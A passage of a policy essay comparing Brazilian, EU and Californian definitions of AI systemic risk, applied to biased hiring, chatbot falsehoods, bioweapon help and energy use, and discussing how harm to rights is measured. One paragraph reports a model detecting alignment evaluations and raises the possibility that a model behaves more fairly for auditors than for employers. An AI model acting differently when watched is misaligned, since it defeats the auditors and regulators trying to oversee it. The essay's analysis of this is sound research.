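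The state laws largely leave that choice to the large developer, which sets its own thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Neither law sets a maximum acceptable probability. Both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about the risk, but exempt those that are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that chose the one-in-a-million estimate in good faith and on reasonable grounds would not violate that rule, even if the true figure turned out to be 1 in 1,000.

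## The same harms under each definition

Applying four of these laws to the same harms makes it easier to see where they differ. Each of these harms could affect a great many people:

1. Many firms screen job applicants with one mid-sized open model, trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, that is biased against some groups.
2. A widely used chatbot makes false statements at scale.
3. A frontier model, one of the most advanced, gives somebody substantial help towards a biological weapon.
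4. Large models use a great deal of energy and water.

A law on systemic risk has to decide which harms count, which models or services it covers, and what companies must then do. Legislators often merge these decisions, although any one of them can leave a harm unregulated. For example, the hiring model could do the kind of damage a law describes and still be too small for the law to cover.

In the table, "yes" means that a law's rules on systemic risk, or on catastrophic risk in California, would cover the harm. Hacker and colleagues have analyzed discrimination, false statements and environmental harm under the two EU laws, but some of their conclusions are open to challenge. The answers for Brazil's bill and SB 53 are interpretations of the wording that no court ruling or published analysis supports. The Brazilian answers apply to the Senate's text. The Chamber was still discussing that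 text on October 1, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

| Harm | Brazil's bill (interpretation) | EU AI Act and Code | Digital Services Act | SB 53 (interpretation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring through a mid-sized model | Yes: "significant impact" on the rights to equality and work | No: not "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and below 10^25 | No: the list includes discrimination, but hiring tools are not platforms or search engines | No: no deaths, property damage or listed conduct, and below 10^26 |
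| False statements from a chatbot | Disputed: "fundamental rights" may not include the integrity of information | Disputed: "specific to the high-impact capabilities" | Yes for web searches on a designated service; disputed for chat, which may be a "related system" | No: not listed conduct |
| Help with a biological weapon | Yes: "significant impact" on life and health | Yes: one of the Code's four specified risks | Disputed: the list includes public security, but a private answer may not spread | Yes, if the help is expert-level and the model is above 10^26 |
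| Energy and water use | Disputed: "individual and social" rights may leave out the environment | Disputed: "specific to the high-impact capabilities" | Disputed: the list does not mention the environment | No: no listed conduct and no "single incident" |

### Biased hiring

The hiring case fits Brazil's definition easily. The bias harms an individual right (equal treatment) and a social right (work), so it would qualify even if a court required harm to both kinds. The bill has no compute threshold, and a developer can reasonably expect employers to screen applicants with a general-purpose system. Giving the model away would probably not exempt the developer from Art. 30. The article refers to systems offered "for commercial purposes", but it also expressly includes systems under free and open-source licenses, and including them would have little effect if free release were enough for an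 exemption.

The model was trained with only 60 percent of the compute at which the EU AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities. The Commission could try to designate it because so many businesses use it, but would have to show an impact equivalent to those capabilities.

Hacker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk under the Act. They make a good case that it meets the condition about the Union market, because biased hiring keeps workers out of the jobs that suit them best, and biased credit scoring restricts access to capital. Their case that the risk is specific to advanced models is weaker. They describe the evidence on model size and bias as mixed, although implicit bias seems to grow with size in some model families. They add that people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more.

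None of this helps applicants whom a mid-sized model rejects. A cheap open model may well be used in more hiring tools than an expensive frontier model, so the argument from wide use could equally apply to models that the Act leaves out.

The Digital Services Act explicitly names non-discrimination, so a designated platform that showed engineering jobs mostly to men would have to address the disparity. The Act does not cover an employer's screening tool.

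Other rules cover much of what these definitions miss. Art. 14 of Brazil's bill lists recruitment and candidate screening as high-risk uses, and Gomes's text gives the employer and the developer separate duties. The employer must check the tool's results for unlawful discrimination, and both must take measures against bias. Art. 25 requires an assessment of the system's effects on rights, and the conclusions are public. Rejected applicants can demand an explanation and a human review.

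The most useful rule for a shared fault is in Art. 25, § 7. A company that discovers an unexpected and relevant risk to people's rights must immediately tell the regulator and the other companies in the chain. If one of a hundred employers traced its wrongful rejections to the model, it would have to tell the developer, which would then have to tell the other 99. This rule addresses the spread of a fault more directly than the bill's rules on systemic risk do, but it depends on somebody noticing the fault.

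An employer might not check whether its tool is high-risk, because the preliminary assessment is optional. CGI.br, Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, says this contradicts the law's risk-based approach and recommends making the assessment compulsory. Art. 14 also exempts AI that does not influence a decision or that performs only a narrow procedural task. Some employers will probably describe sorting résumés that way, although the order in which a recruiter reads them can easily affect who gets an interview.

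The EU's high-risk rules will also cover hiring tools once they apply, but mostly one tool at a time.

Hacker and colleagues distinguish the failure of a single, widely used model from correlated failures, in which several models fail together, for example because they were trained on similar data. Suppose the hundred employers were split evenly among ten models that all had the same bias. The rejected applicants would be no better off, but each developer would see a problem at only ten firms. Brazil's definition refers to the effects of "a" system, and the EU's duties apply to each provider's own model, so both laws could easily miss the combined harm.

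### False statements

A chatbot that invents a safe dose for a medicine threatens the right to health, and one that gives the wrong election date threatens the right to vote. Both rights are fundamental in Brazil, so such false statements could meet the definition in Art. 4, XXX. A gradual loss of trust in information is harder to fit under it. Art. 31 lists the integrity of information separately from fundamental rights, which suggests that the drafters did not consider it one of them.

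The dispute makes little practical difference, because Art. 31 requires the developer of any generative system to mitigate foreseeable risks to the integrity of information. Art. 77 leaves the circulation of online content that may affect free expression to a separate law, but it is a poor defense for a chatbot's developer because Art. 31 deals with what a system produces. CGI.br wants to delete Art. 77 because it would keep regulators away from harmful AI used in content moderation.

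Hacker and colleagues find only "a narrow road" to treating false statements as a systemic risk under the EU AI Act. Newer models make fewer false statements, so the risk hardly seems specific to the most advanced models. But they also argue that an advanced model writes more convincingly and may cite sources that look right but mislead, so people are more likely to act on its errors.

This test is stricter than the one applied to discrimination, where wider use was a reason to call the risk systemic. Suppose an older chatbot gets 10 percent of answers wrong and has 10 million users, while a newer one gets 4 percent wrong and has 200 million. If every user asks one question, the older chatbot makes 1 million false statements and the newer one makes 8 million. If wider use can make discrimination specific to advanced models, it should also make false statements specific to them.

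The stricter test fits the Act better. Article 3(65) already counts a model's reach towards its impact on the market, and if reach also counted as a capability, the word "specific" would exclude little. Discrimination by a frontier model is therefore also disputed, and the case for including it rests mainly on the evidence that subtle bias grows with model size. For false statements, the argument about persuasive errors is stronger, because writing convincingly is a capability.

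Appendix 1.3 of the Code of Practice lists invented facts only as a possible *source* of systemic risk, and a provider can consider that source and then dismiss it. Hacker and colleagues therefore also overstate the Code when they say it explicitly recognizes invented facts as a potential systemic risk.

The model behind a widely used chatbot was probably trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, so the Act's systemic-risk rules would apply to it. Its provider already has to test the model and report incidents, but under the Act's definition of systemic risk, it could leave false statements out of its risk assessment. The Act's risk-management rules for high-risk systems mostly wouldn't address those statements either, because most chatbot conversations fall outside the listed uses.

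The Digital Services Act handles this harm best. It treats false statements about voting as a risk to elections and false statements about a person as a risk to fundamental rights. ChatGPT's designation brings at least its web searches under these rules. But a chatbot with 40 million users in the EU would not be covered, even if it made more errors than ChatGPT.

False medical advice could conceivably kill more than 50 people, but it is not among the kinds of conduct that SB 53 lists.

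### Help with a biological weapon

With this harm, the EU AI Act comes closest to working as intended. A frontier model is likely to be covered, and the Code requires every signatory of its safety chapter to assess the risk. The harm also fits the Act's definition, and Hacker and colleagues use weapons as an example of a risk that can be specific to advanced models.

SB 53 names the danger just as clearly but sets a higher bar for the model's help, which must be "expert-level". If a model saved a trained biologist several weeks of work, the help would be substantial, but the developer could argue that it was not expert-level because the biologist already had the expertise. The model must also have been trained using more than 10^26 operations, so a model that most people would consider frontier may not count as a "frontier model" in California.

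Brazil's definition would cover an attack because it would harm life and health, and the definition includes effects that are only "potential". But Art. 29 requires developers to consider the purposes for which they can reasonably expect people to use a system, and few would describe building a weapon as an expected purpose. Art. 8, on human oversight of high-risk AI, mentions reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the drafters had suitable wording and left it out of Art. 29.

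The developer would still have to mitigate the risk under Art. 31, which covers all reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights. But the bill does not require a particular test of whether a model can help with a weapon. It prohibits autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, but not AI that helps with biological weapons.

The Digital Services Act could cover the danger only if the model were part of a designated service. Even then, the illegal content category fits poorly. Hacker and colleagues explain that under Recital 80 this risk needs an element of dissemination or amplification, and instructions a chatbot gives one person in private hardly spread. The Commission would have a better case under public security or public health.

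### Energy and water use

Hacker and colleagues conclude that environmental damage is a systemic risk under the EU AI Act because the most advanced models use disproportionately more resources, especially "reasoning" models, which compute for longer before they answer. The Code also includes risks to the environment among those providers must consider.

This is the weakest of the three conclusions. A better chip or more efficient software can reduce a model's energy use without changing its capabilities. Total use also depends on demand. If a large model uses 20 units of energy per answer and gives 10 million answers a day, it uses 200 million units a day. A small model that uses one unit per answer but gives a billion answers a day uses five times as much, and the Act's systemic-risk rules would probably not cover the small model.

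The condition about the Union market is also hard to apply to environmental damage. Hacker and colleagues cite work by the European Environment Agency and the European Central Bank on how such damage affects the economy, but a regulator would have to attribute a significant part of it to AI models. The definition refers to "models" in the plural, so it might be possible to add their effects together, but each provider would then have to assess a harm to which its own model contributed only a small share.

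The Act does have a more modest rule on energy. Providers of general-purpose models normally have to include a model's known or estimated energy consumption in their technical documentation under Annex XI, which does not mention water.

For the Digital Services Act, Hacker and colleagues rely on scholars who argue that climate damage threatens health and other rights, because people need a habitable planet to enjoy any right. The premise is true, but that reasoning would make almost any use of electricity by a large platform a systemic risk. Kaesling and Wolf, whom Hacker and colleagues cite in support, also use sustainability to show how hard it is to separate systemic risks from local ones.

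Brazil's bill addresses energy mainly through Art. 30, which requires developers of systems with systemic risk to design them to use less energy and fewer resources, whatever made the risk systemic. The developer of a chatbot that posed systemic risk because it discriminated would therefore have this duty, but the developer of a system that used as much energy and as many resources without harming any individual or social right would not. Art. 31 partly fills this gap by requiring developers of all generative systems to mitigate foreseeable risks to the environment. The bill does not apply to companies that only provide infrastructure for storing and transporting data, which could exclude some data center operators.

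### Definition, coverage and duty

The hiring case shows why Hacker and colleagues want the AI Act to separate the definition of systemic risk from the rules on which models have extra duties. A mid-sized model may be too small to justify expensive testing, but the harm to applicants would be just as systemic as with a larger one.

The Digital Services Act best describes which harms count, because it lists discrimination and elections regardless of how advanced the technology is. But it doesn't mention faults that pass from a model into other companies' products. The AI Act covers these with the phrase "propagated at scale across the value chain". Its definition would probably include the hiring case if it had no conditions about advanced capabilities and the Union market. SB 53 is the only one of the four laws that sets a minimum amount of harm.

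Coverage is harder to judge, because the best measure depends on what a law regulates. Counting users works well for a platform, which knows roughly how many it has. It would work badly for the open hiring model, since anyone can download a copy and the developer may not know how many employers use it. For models, the AI Act's combination of a compute threshold and individual designation is the most practical, although designation should no longer depend on a comparison with the most advanced models. Brazil's method is the least reliable, because the developer makes the first decision about its own system.

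The EU Code imposes the most demanding duties, because a signatory must decide how much risk is acceptable and hold back a model that exceeds that level. The Digital Services Act adds a yearly outside audit. Brazil's Art. 31 covers the widest range of harms but gives very little guidance on how to reduce them. Providers therefore have the most detailed instructions for weapons and cyberattacks, and the vaguest for discrimination and false statements.

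### Published comparisons

Published comparisons of the Brazilian and EU texts mostly cover duties. *Matriz comparada de obrigações* (2025), from the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio, counts 68 duties in the Brazilian bill and 43 in the EU AI Act. The 2024 edition counted 39 in the EU Act and found Brazilian parallels for 13 of them. Legislators did not amend the EU Act between the two editions, so the totals depend a good deal on how one divides a law into duties.

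The 2025 edition also differs from the reading given here in ways that affect the results. It lists the seven requirements of Art. 30 under generative AI in general, without the condition that the system pose a systemic risk. It omits Art. 31, which covers false statements and environmental harm more fully than any other article. It describes the preliminary assessment in Art. 12 as mandatory, although it is optional. ITS Rio calls its study exploratory, so these differences may be simplifications.

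*Brazil's AI Act*, a comparison by the law firm Barbieri Advogados, describes the EU Act as mainly a market regulation and Brazil's bill as both a market regulation and a rights instrument. The table supports this for systemic risk, since the Brazilian answers depend entirely on rights. But the firm also expects a good EU Act compliance program to satisfy most of Brazil's requirements, which seems too optimistic for general-purpose models. A company that assessed only the Code's four specified risks would still have to examine its model's effects on the environment, free expression and access to information before offering it commercially in Brazil.

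## Why harm to rights and society is hard to measure

A developer needs some idea of how much harm its hiring model does before it can tell whether the model has a "significant impact" on rights under Brazil's bill. Bank regulators similarly need to know how badly a bank would fare in a crisis, and economists can tell them with a single figure.

### A number from finance

Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, estimate how much capital a financial firm would lack in a crisis, which they define as a fall of more than 10 percent in the stock market within a month. Their formula is:

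SRISK = kD − (1 − k) × W × (1 − LRMES)

- **D** is the book value of the firm's debt.
- **W** is the market value of its equity, meaning what all its shares are worth.
- **k** is the fraction of its assets that the firm should hold as capital, which they set at 8 percent.
- **LRMES**, the long-run marginal expected shortfall, is the fraction of its share value that the firm would probably lose in the crisis.

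Suppose a bank has debts of $900 billion and shares worth $100 billion, and its shares would lose 40 percent of their value in a crisis. Then kD is $72 billion, and the second part of the formula is 0.92 × 100 × 0.6, or $55.2 billion. The bank's SRISK is the difference, $16.8 billion. Today the bank has $20 billion more equity than it needs, because 8 percent of its $1,000 billion in assets is $80 billion.

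The sum of all firms' shortfalls is the amount a government would have to provide to rescue the financial system. Firms with spare capital count as zero because they are unlikely to pass it on to failing firms in a crisis. Using data from early 2005, the method ranked Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns among the largest contributors to systemic risk, about three years before they collapsed. Firms' figures from before the crisis also helped predict how much capital the Federal Reserve later gave them, so economists could check SRISK against events.

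Economists still argue about SRISK. A Federal Reserve research note (2020) finds that it is generally too low because of how it defines a shortfall, and proposes a corrected version. Brownlees and Engle found that SRISK's ranking of firms agreed only modestly with rankings from other risk measures. But anyone who doubts the result can recalculate it from the same balance sheets and share prices.

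For AI and rights, most of the inputs don't exist. The nearest equivalent to D is probably the number of decisions that depend on a model, since both indicate how much is at stake. W has no equivalent, because nobody knows how much discrimination or false information a society can absorb before its institutions stop working. There is also no agreed minimum reserve of public trust to take the place of k. Economists estimate LRMES from years of daily share prices, but rights have no price. They can also add the shortfalls of different banks because every shortfall is in dollars, while harms to different rights have no common unit.

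Without these inputs, an assessor has to start with how the model behaves in a test, then work outward to its use in products, the people who encounter those products, the harm they suffer and the effect on society. The assessor loses some information at each step.

### What a test of bias measures

Researchers usually test a hiring model by changing the applicant's identity and keeping the qualifications the same. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models pairs of profiles that differed only in the name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. The models had to answer yes or no to inviting each applicant to a phone screen. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, matched to real American job postings.

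GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favored White names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, none significantly favored White names and nine significantly favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Two of those nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favored men, while most later models favored women.

Which gender a model favors can depend on what it is asked. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary for each applicant. The study used 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and had every model judge them both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The male versions got the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role,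 by 0.98 to 2.82 percent. DeepSeek favored women for the phone screen in the other study and men on pay in this one, though the two studies may have tested different versions of the model.

Some of the difference comes from the design. In the salary study, the résumés also contained stereotyped descriptions, such as "technical lead" for a man and "people manager" for a woman. Where Keita and colleagues could detect a separate effect of the name, title and pronouns, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. So a model doesn't have a single amount of bias that a test can reveal, and a developer could truthfully report either the phone-screen result or the salary result alone.

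A model may also detect that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. This doesn't prove that the model changed its behavior, and a plain request to rate a résumé probably gives fewer clues than a scenario staged to tempt the model into breaking rules. Still, a model that detected the test could treat applicants more evenly for an auditor than for an employer, and the auditor couldn't tell from the scores.

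### A gap of two percentage points

Small gaps are hard to detect outside the laboratory. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 50 percent of men and 48 percent of women who are equally qualified. An auditor wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap, and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is none. The standard formula for the number of cases needed in each group is:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

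Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance level, 0.84 corresponds to the 80 percent power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two recommendation rates. The result is 7.84 × 0.4996 ÷ 0.0004, or about 9,800 men and 9,800 women.

Few employers have that many applicants for one job. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 156 employers that used the same screening company, and the average position drew 2,404 applications. If half came from women, chance alone could easily produce a two-point gap. Gao and colleagues could detect gaps of less than half a point because the two profiles in each pair were identical except for the name. Real applicants differ in many other ways, so Gao and colleagues gained precision by making the test less realistic.

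Yet if the tool made 10 million decisions about women, the two-point gap would mean 200,000 fewer recommendations for them. Whether that is "significant" depends on which test one uses. The gap is statistically significant, because chance would almost never produce it among so many people. But it isn't significant under the "four-fifths rule" in American employment law, by which investigators generally look for a group whose selection rate is less than 80 percent of the most successful group's. The women's rate of 48 percent is 96 percent of the highest rate, 50 percent.

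Under Brazil's bill, a developer could cite the 96 percent, while the regulator (ANPD) could cite the 200,000 women. Statistics can show that the gap exists, but deciding whether it matters enough to trigger legal duties is a value judgment, which the bill leaves first to the developer. It would be better for the ANPD to publish both a ratio and a number of people for common kinds of decision, if its general power to make rules extends that far, so that developers could not choose whichever figure made the gap look smaller.

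### From the model to the product

A company that builds a hiring tool adds instructions to the model, and each employer adds a job posting. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested how the posting's wording affects the scores that six models, which anyone can download, give to candidates. "Agentic" wording, which stresses qualities such as decisiveness, lowered female candidates' scores, and "communal" wording, which stresses qualities such as empathy, partly reversed the effect. Coded language that excludes some groups sharply lowered non-White candidates' scores.

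The developer of a model doesn't write employers' job postings and usually never sees them. If the developer tests the model on neutral postings, it may find almost no bias, even if the model discriminates heavily at particular employers. An employer can test its tool in the real setting, but it has too few applicants to detect anything except a large gap between groups.

### Persuasion in a study and in ordinary use

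Manipulation is one of the EU Code's four specified risks, and studies of persuasion show that results depend heavily on the setting. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI model or a human, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

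In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports experiments with 19,145 people in which models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, though some models were much more persuasive than others.

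Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conversations that weren't set up for it. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

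The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, that is about 1 percentage point compared with 21. The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people in its group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to encourage discussion of it. When the subject did come up, it also had little effect, perhaps because the chatbot's remarks on it were brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

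The two sets of results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much influence a conversation can have when people are paid to take part, usually for about 14 minutes, whereas Velez and colleagues also measured how often such influence reaches people in ordinary use. The second study is the better guide for estimating the harm that chatbots do today, while the first is more useful for estimating what a campaign could achieve if it got people to talk to its chatbot at length. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

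In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the persuasive power seen in studies has not appeared in the real world. The eight-week experiment supports this, but it could miss an effect large enough to matter politically, since some elections are decided by less than a percentage point. It estimated an effect of 1 percentage point, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on that question could be zero. To detect a one-point shift as reliably as in the hiring example, the researchers would have needed roughly 37,000 people instead of the 2,566 who finished.

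### When the same people lose out every time

An average can also hide who is harmed. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of nearly 4.2 million applications from pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Across all applications, its models recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

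When the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6 percent failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Equal treatment there would have produced another 11,513 recommendations for Black applicants and 29,320 for Asian applicants. The true totals are probably higher, because only about 40 percent of applicants had stated their race.

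The researchers could also use the records to follow one person from employer to employer. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent got no recommendations, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. pymetrics normally kept an applicant's game results for 330 days, so different models scored the same results. By contrast, in an earlier experiment with about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was about what chance would predict.

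This is the best evidence for the danger that many employers using one supplier will reject the same people, but it doesn't fully match the example of the hundred hiring tools. The pymetrics models score games rather than résumés, and most employers had their own model. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. The ten people in the example whom all hundred employers reject would therefore be an extreme case. A milder version can still do harm. With a realistic choice of jobs, an applicant would need to apply for 25 to get the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

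Some researchers doubt that shared algorithms are harmful in themselves. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a company could combine many algorithms into one that performs at least as well as they did separately. This answers the concern about accuracy, but if the combined algorithm gave every employer the same score for the same person, the people with the lowest scores would still have nowhere else to apply. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) cites a theoretical model in which sharing an algorithm can leave employers worse off and applicants better off on average. Even if applicants are better off on average, every employer could still reject a small group of them.

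### From a rejection to an effect on society

If employers hire one in ten of the applicants whom a tool recommends, the 200,000 missing recommendations would mean 20,000 fewer jobs for women. Employers would presumably fill most of those posts with men, so total employment would hardly change. National statistics on jobs or output might therefore not show that women had lost work because of their sex.

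No single organization has all the records needed to find out what happened to those women. The developer knows how its model behaves, the employer knows whom it hired, and perhaps only a tax authority knows who was still out of work a year later. The pymetrics records end with the recommendation, so they can't show how many of the people rejected by every model gave up looking for work.

Other victims never appear in the records. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, models played job seekers, and coded job postings made the non-White characters less interested in applying. These simulations are weak evidence about people. But if real applicants reacted the same way, the employer's rejection rates would look fair because they would leave out everyone the posting had discouraged from applying.

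A system can also distort the data that people use to judge it. Hacker and colleagues give the example of predictive policing, in which past bias influences where the police send officers. If the police send more patrols to a neighborhood because a model predicts more crime there, they will record more offenses there, and the new figures will seem to confirm the prediction. To find the error, an assessor needs a measure of crime that doesn't depend on patrols, such as a survey of victims.

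Slow harms are even harder to measure because other things change before the harm appears. If tutoring products explain fractions badly, the damage might first appear in national examinations several years later, after schools had changed their textbooks, teachers and software. A trial like the one on basic income can isolate a chatbot's effect, but only because at least half the users have an ordinary version. Researchers cannot study damage to public debate this way, because they cannot give half of a society a damaged debate and the other half a healthy one, then compare them after ten years.

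### Compared with what, and caused by whom?

The size of a harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. Keita and colleagues report that in the experiment with 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo's bias was almost identical, so the model did substantial harm compared with equal treatment but practically none compared with existing practice. By the latter standard, many of the later models would even count as an improvement for Black applicants, although they created a smaller disadvantage for White applicants.

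The laws mostly don't specify which comparison to use. For fundamental rights, equal treatment is the better standard, since an applicant's right doesn't become weaker because human recruiters used to violate it too. Existing practice also matters when a regulator is deciding whether to suspend a system, because suspension may bring back the recruiters. Persuasion raises the same problem. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that whether AI leaves people better informed depends on how accurate it is compared with the advocacy it replaces, much of which is selective or misleading.

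Comparison with existing practice is also becoming harder. According to Bommasani and colleagues, more than 90 percent of American employers already use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. Researchers can still compare one tool with another, but they will have trouble finding similar employers that don't use any.

Responsibility is also hard to divide. Suppose a model discriminates against women by four percentage points when it reads assertive job postings, and the gap disappears if the employer changes either the model or the wording. The developer and the employer can each correctly say that the other could have removed the whole gap. If an assessor held each company responsible for the harm it could have prevented, their shares would add up to eight points, twice the actual gap. A court can hold both liable, but a developer calculating the systemic risk of its own model has no obvious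 way to work out its share.

Finally, harms to different rights have no common unit. Suppose a bank's AI system asks a million customers for a face scan and this prevents 1,000 thefts. To judge whether the system does more harm than good, an assessor has to decide how many unwanted scans are as bad as one theft, which is a political choice. Combining the harms into a single index would still require that choice, but would hide it in the weights.

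Adding up harms can mislead even when they all involve the same right. If one hiring model denies interviews to 1,000 Black applicants because of their race and another does the same to 1,000 White applicants, the net racial gap is zero, but 2,000 people have lost an interview. The financial risk measure SRISK avoids a similar mistake by counting a bank with spare capital as zero instead of subtracting its surplus from another bank's shortfall. Assessors of discrimination could likewise count everyone each system treated unfairly, without letting one group's gains cancel another's losses.

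### Impact assessments and ordinal scales

None of this means that companies can't assess harm to rights, only that they are unlikely to get one reliable number. The usual alternative is a structured impact assessment. Lemos, Buarque and colleagues (2023), in *Avaliação de Impacto Algorítmico para a proteção dos direitos fundamentais*, propose a method in eight steps for LAPIN, a Brazilian research center:

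1. Describe the system, its purpose, its data and its benefits in detail.
2. Check that the purpose is legal.
3. Decide whether outsiders should take part.
4. Identify and assess the risks.
5. Choose safeguards for the people affected.
6. Judge whether the result is proportionate to the purpose.
7. Assess the risk that remains, and consult a regulator first if it is still high.
8. Document the assessment and publish it, possibly as a summary.

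The third step is the most useful for collective harms. For example, teachers could explain how bad tutoring affects a class, which a developer wouldn't learn from testing one answer at a time. Although the method helps a company decide which questions to ask, the fourth step is still the hard part.

A draft law that a commission of jurists gave Brazil's Senate in 2022 was a little more specific about that step. It required assessors to record the probability of adverse consequences, including the number of people who might be affected, and the severity of those consequences, including the effort needed to mitigate them. This mixes things that should be assessed separately. A system can be certain to harm three people or have a small chance of harming three million, and a grave harm may be easy to prevent. The draft dealt better with slow harms. If the effects could be irreversible or hard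 to reverse, assessors also had to consider early, incomplete or speculative evidence.

LAPIN's report acknowledges that there is no universally accepted way to assess algorithms, and its own method is based on limited experience. One of its three main models came from a trial with ten European organizations, supported by Facebook's AI division. New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias, but Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that the law has had little effect because employers can decide for themselves whether it covers them. They add that the city's guidance doesn't address the difference between results for each position and results for all positions together, so even a proper audit could miss what they found at pymetrics.

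Many assessors rate probability and severity on a scale from 1 to 5. Such a scale is ordinal, meaning that it ranks harms without measuring how far apart they are. It helps assessors decide what to examine first, and it lets them rate a loss of dignity "severe" without giving it a monetary value. But multiplying the ratings can mislead. A harm with severity 5 and probability 1 scores 5, while one with severity 3 and probability 2 scores 6 and seems worse. If each step in severity is actually twice as bad as the one before, the five levels stand for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The first harm then scores 16 and the second 8, which reverses the order without any new evidence about either harm.

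It is safer to report the likelihood and severity ratings separately, along with how many people are exposed and whether the harm is reversible. A regulator could then see that one harm is rare but severe while another is common but mild, and would have to justify prioritizing one over the other.

### Incidents, usage data and expert judgment

Incident reports start from harm that has already happened, so regulators don't have to infer it from test results through a long series of steps. They work best when the failure is obvious. In May 2025, as Velez and colleagues recount, Grok began to insert claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users noticed at once. But a woman whom a hiring tool rejects because of a two-point bias sees only an ordinary rejection. Regulators who relied on incident reports alone would therefore learn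 little about routine discrimination.

Lawsuits can fill part of this gap, because a court can order a company to hand over its records. Gao and colleagues mention a June 2026 ruling in which a federal judge in California let a class action go ahead alleging that Workday's screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. But such cases take years, and someone has to suspect discrimination before a court can order a company to release its records.

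Usage data are the most promising source, because they show how often a risky situation arises. Anthropic analyzed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026. According to Velez and colleagues, about 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01 percent the user asked for a recommendation on how to vote. These shares suggest that a covert campaign through a chatbot would have few opportunities, but at 0.01 percent, 100 million conversations would still include 10,000 requests for voting advice.

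Outsiders generally depend on the company for such figures, including for the choice of categories. In the pymetrics study, by contrast, the company gave the researchers its records under an agreement that let it protect confidential business information but not edit, restrict or veto the research. The result contradicted the company's own earlier, reassuring analysis. A regulator could require similar access for the most widely used models, with safeguards for users' privacy, and would probably learn more from it than from further written assessments. For models that anyone can download, the companies that build products on them would have to supply the data.

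Experts have to judge whatever the data don't cover, but they can be badly wrong about how people will use a system. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it touches so many everyday subjects, tested their chatbot's instructions extensively, and expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the argument at least once. After five weeks, only a third had. They discovered the mistake because they had recorded their prediction and then counted. A developer that predicts its model's effect on rights could do the same by publishing an estimate before release of how many people the model will affect, then publishing the actual number a year later.
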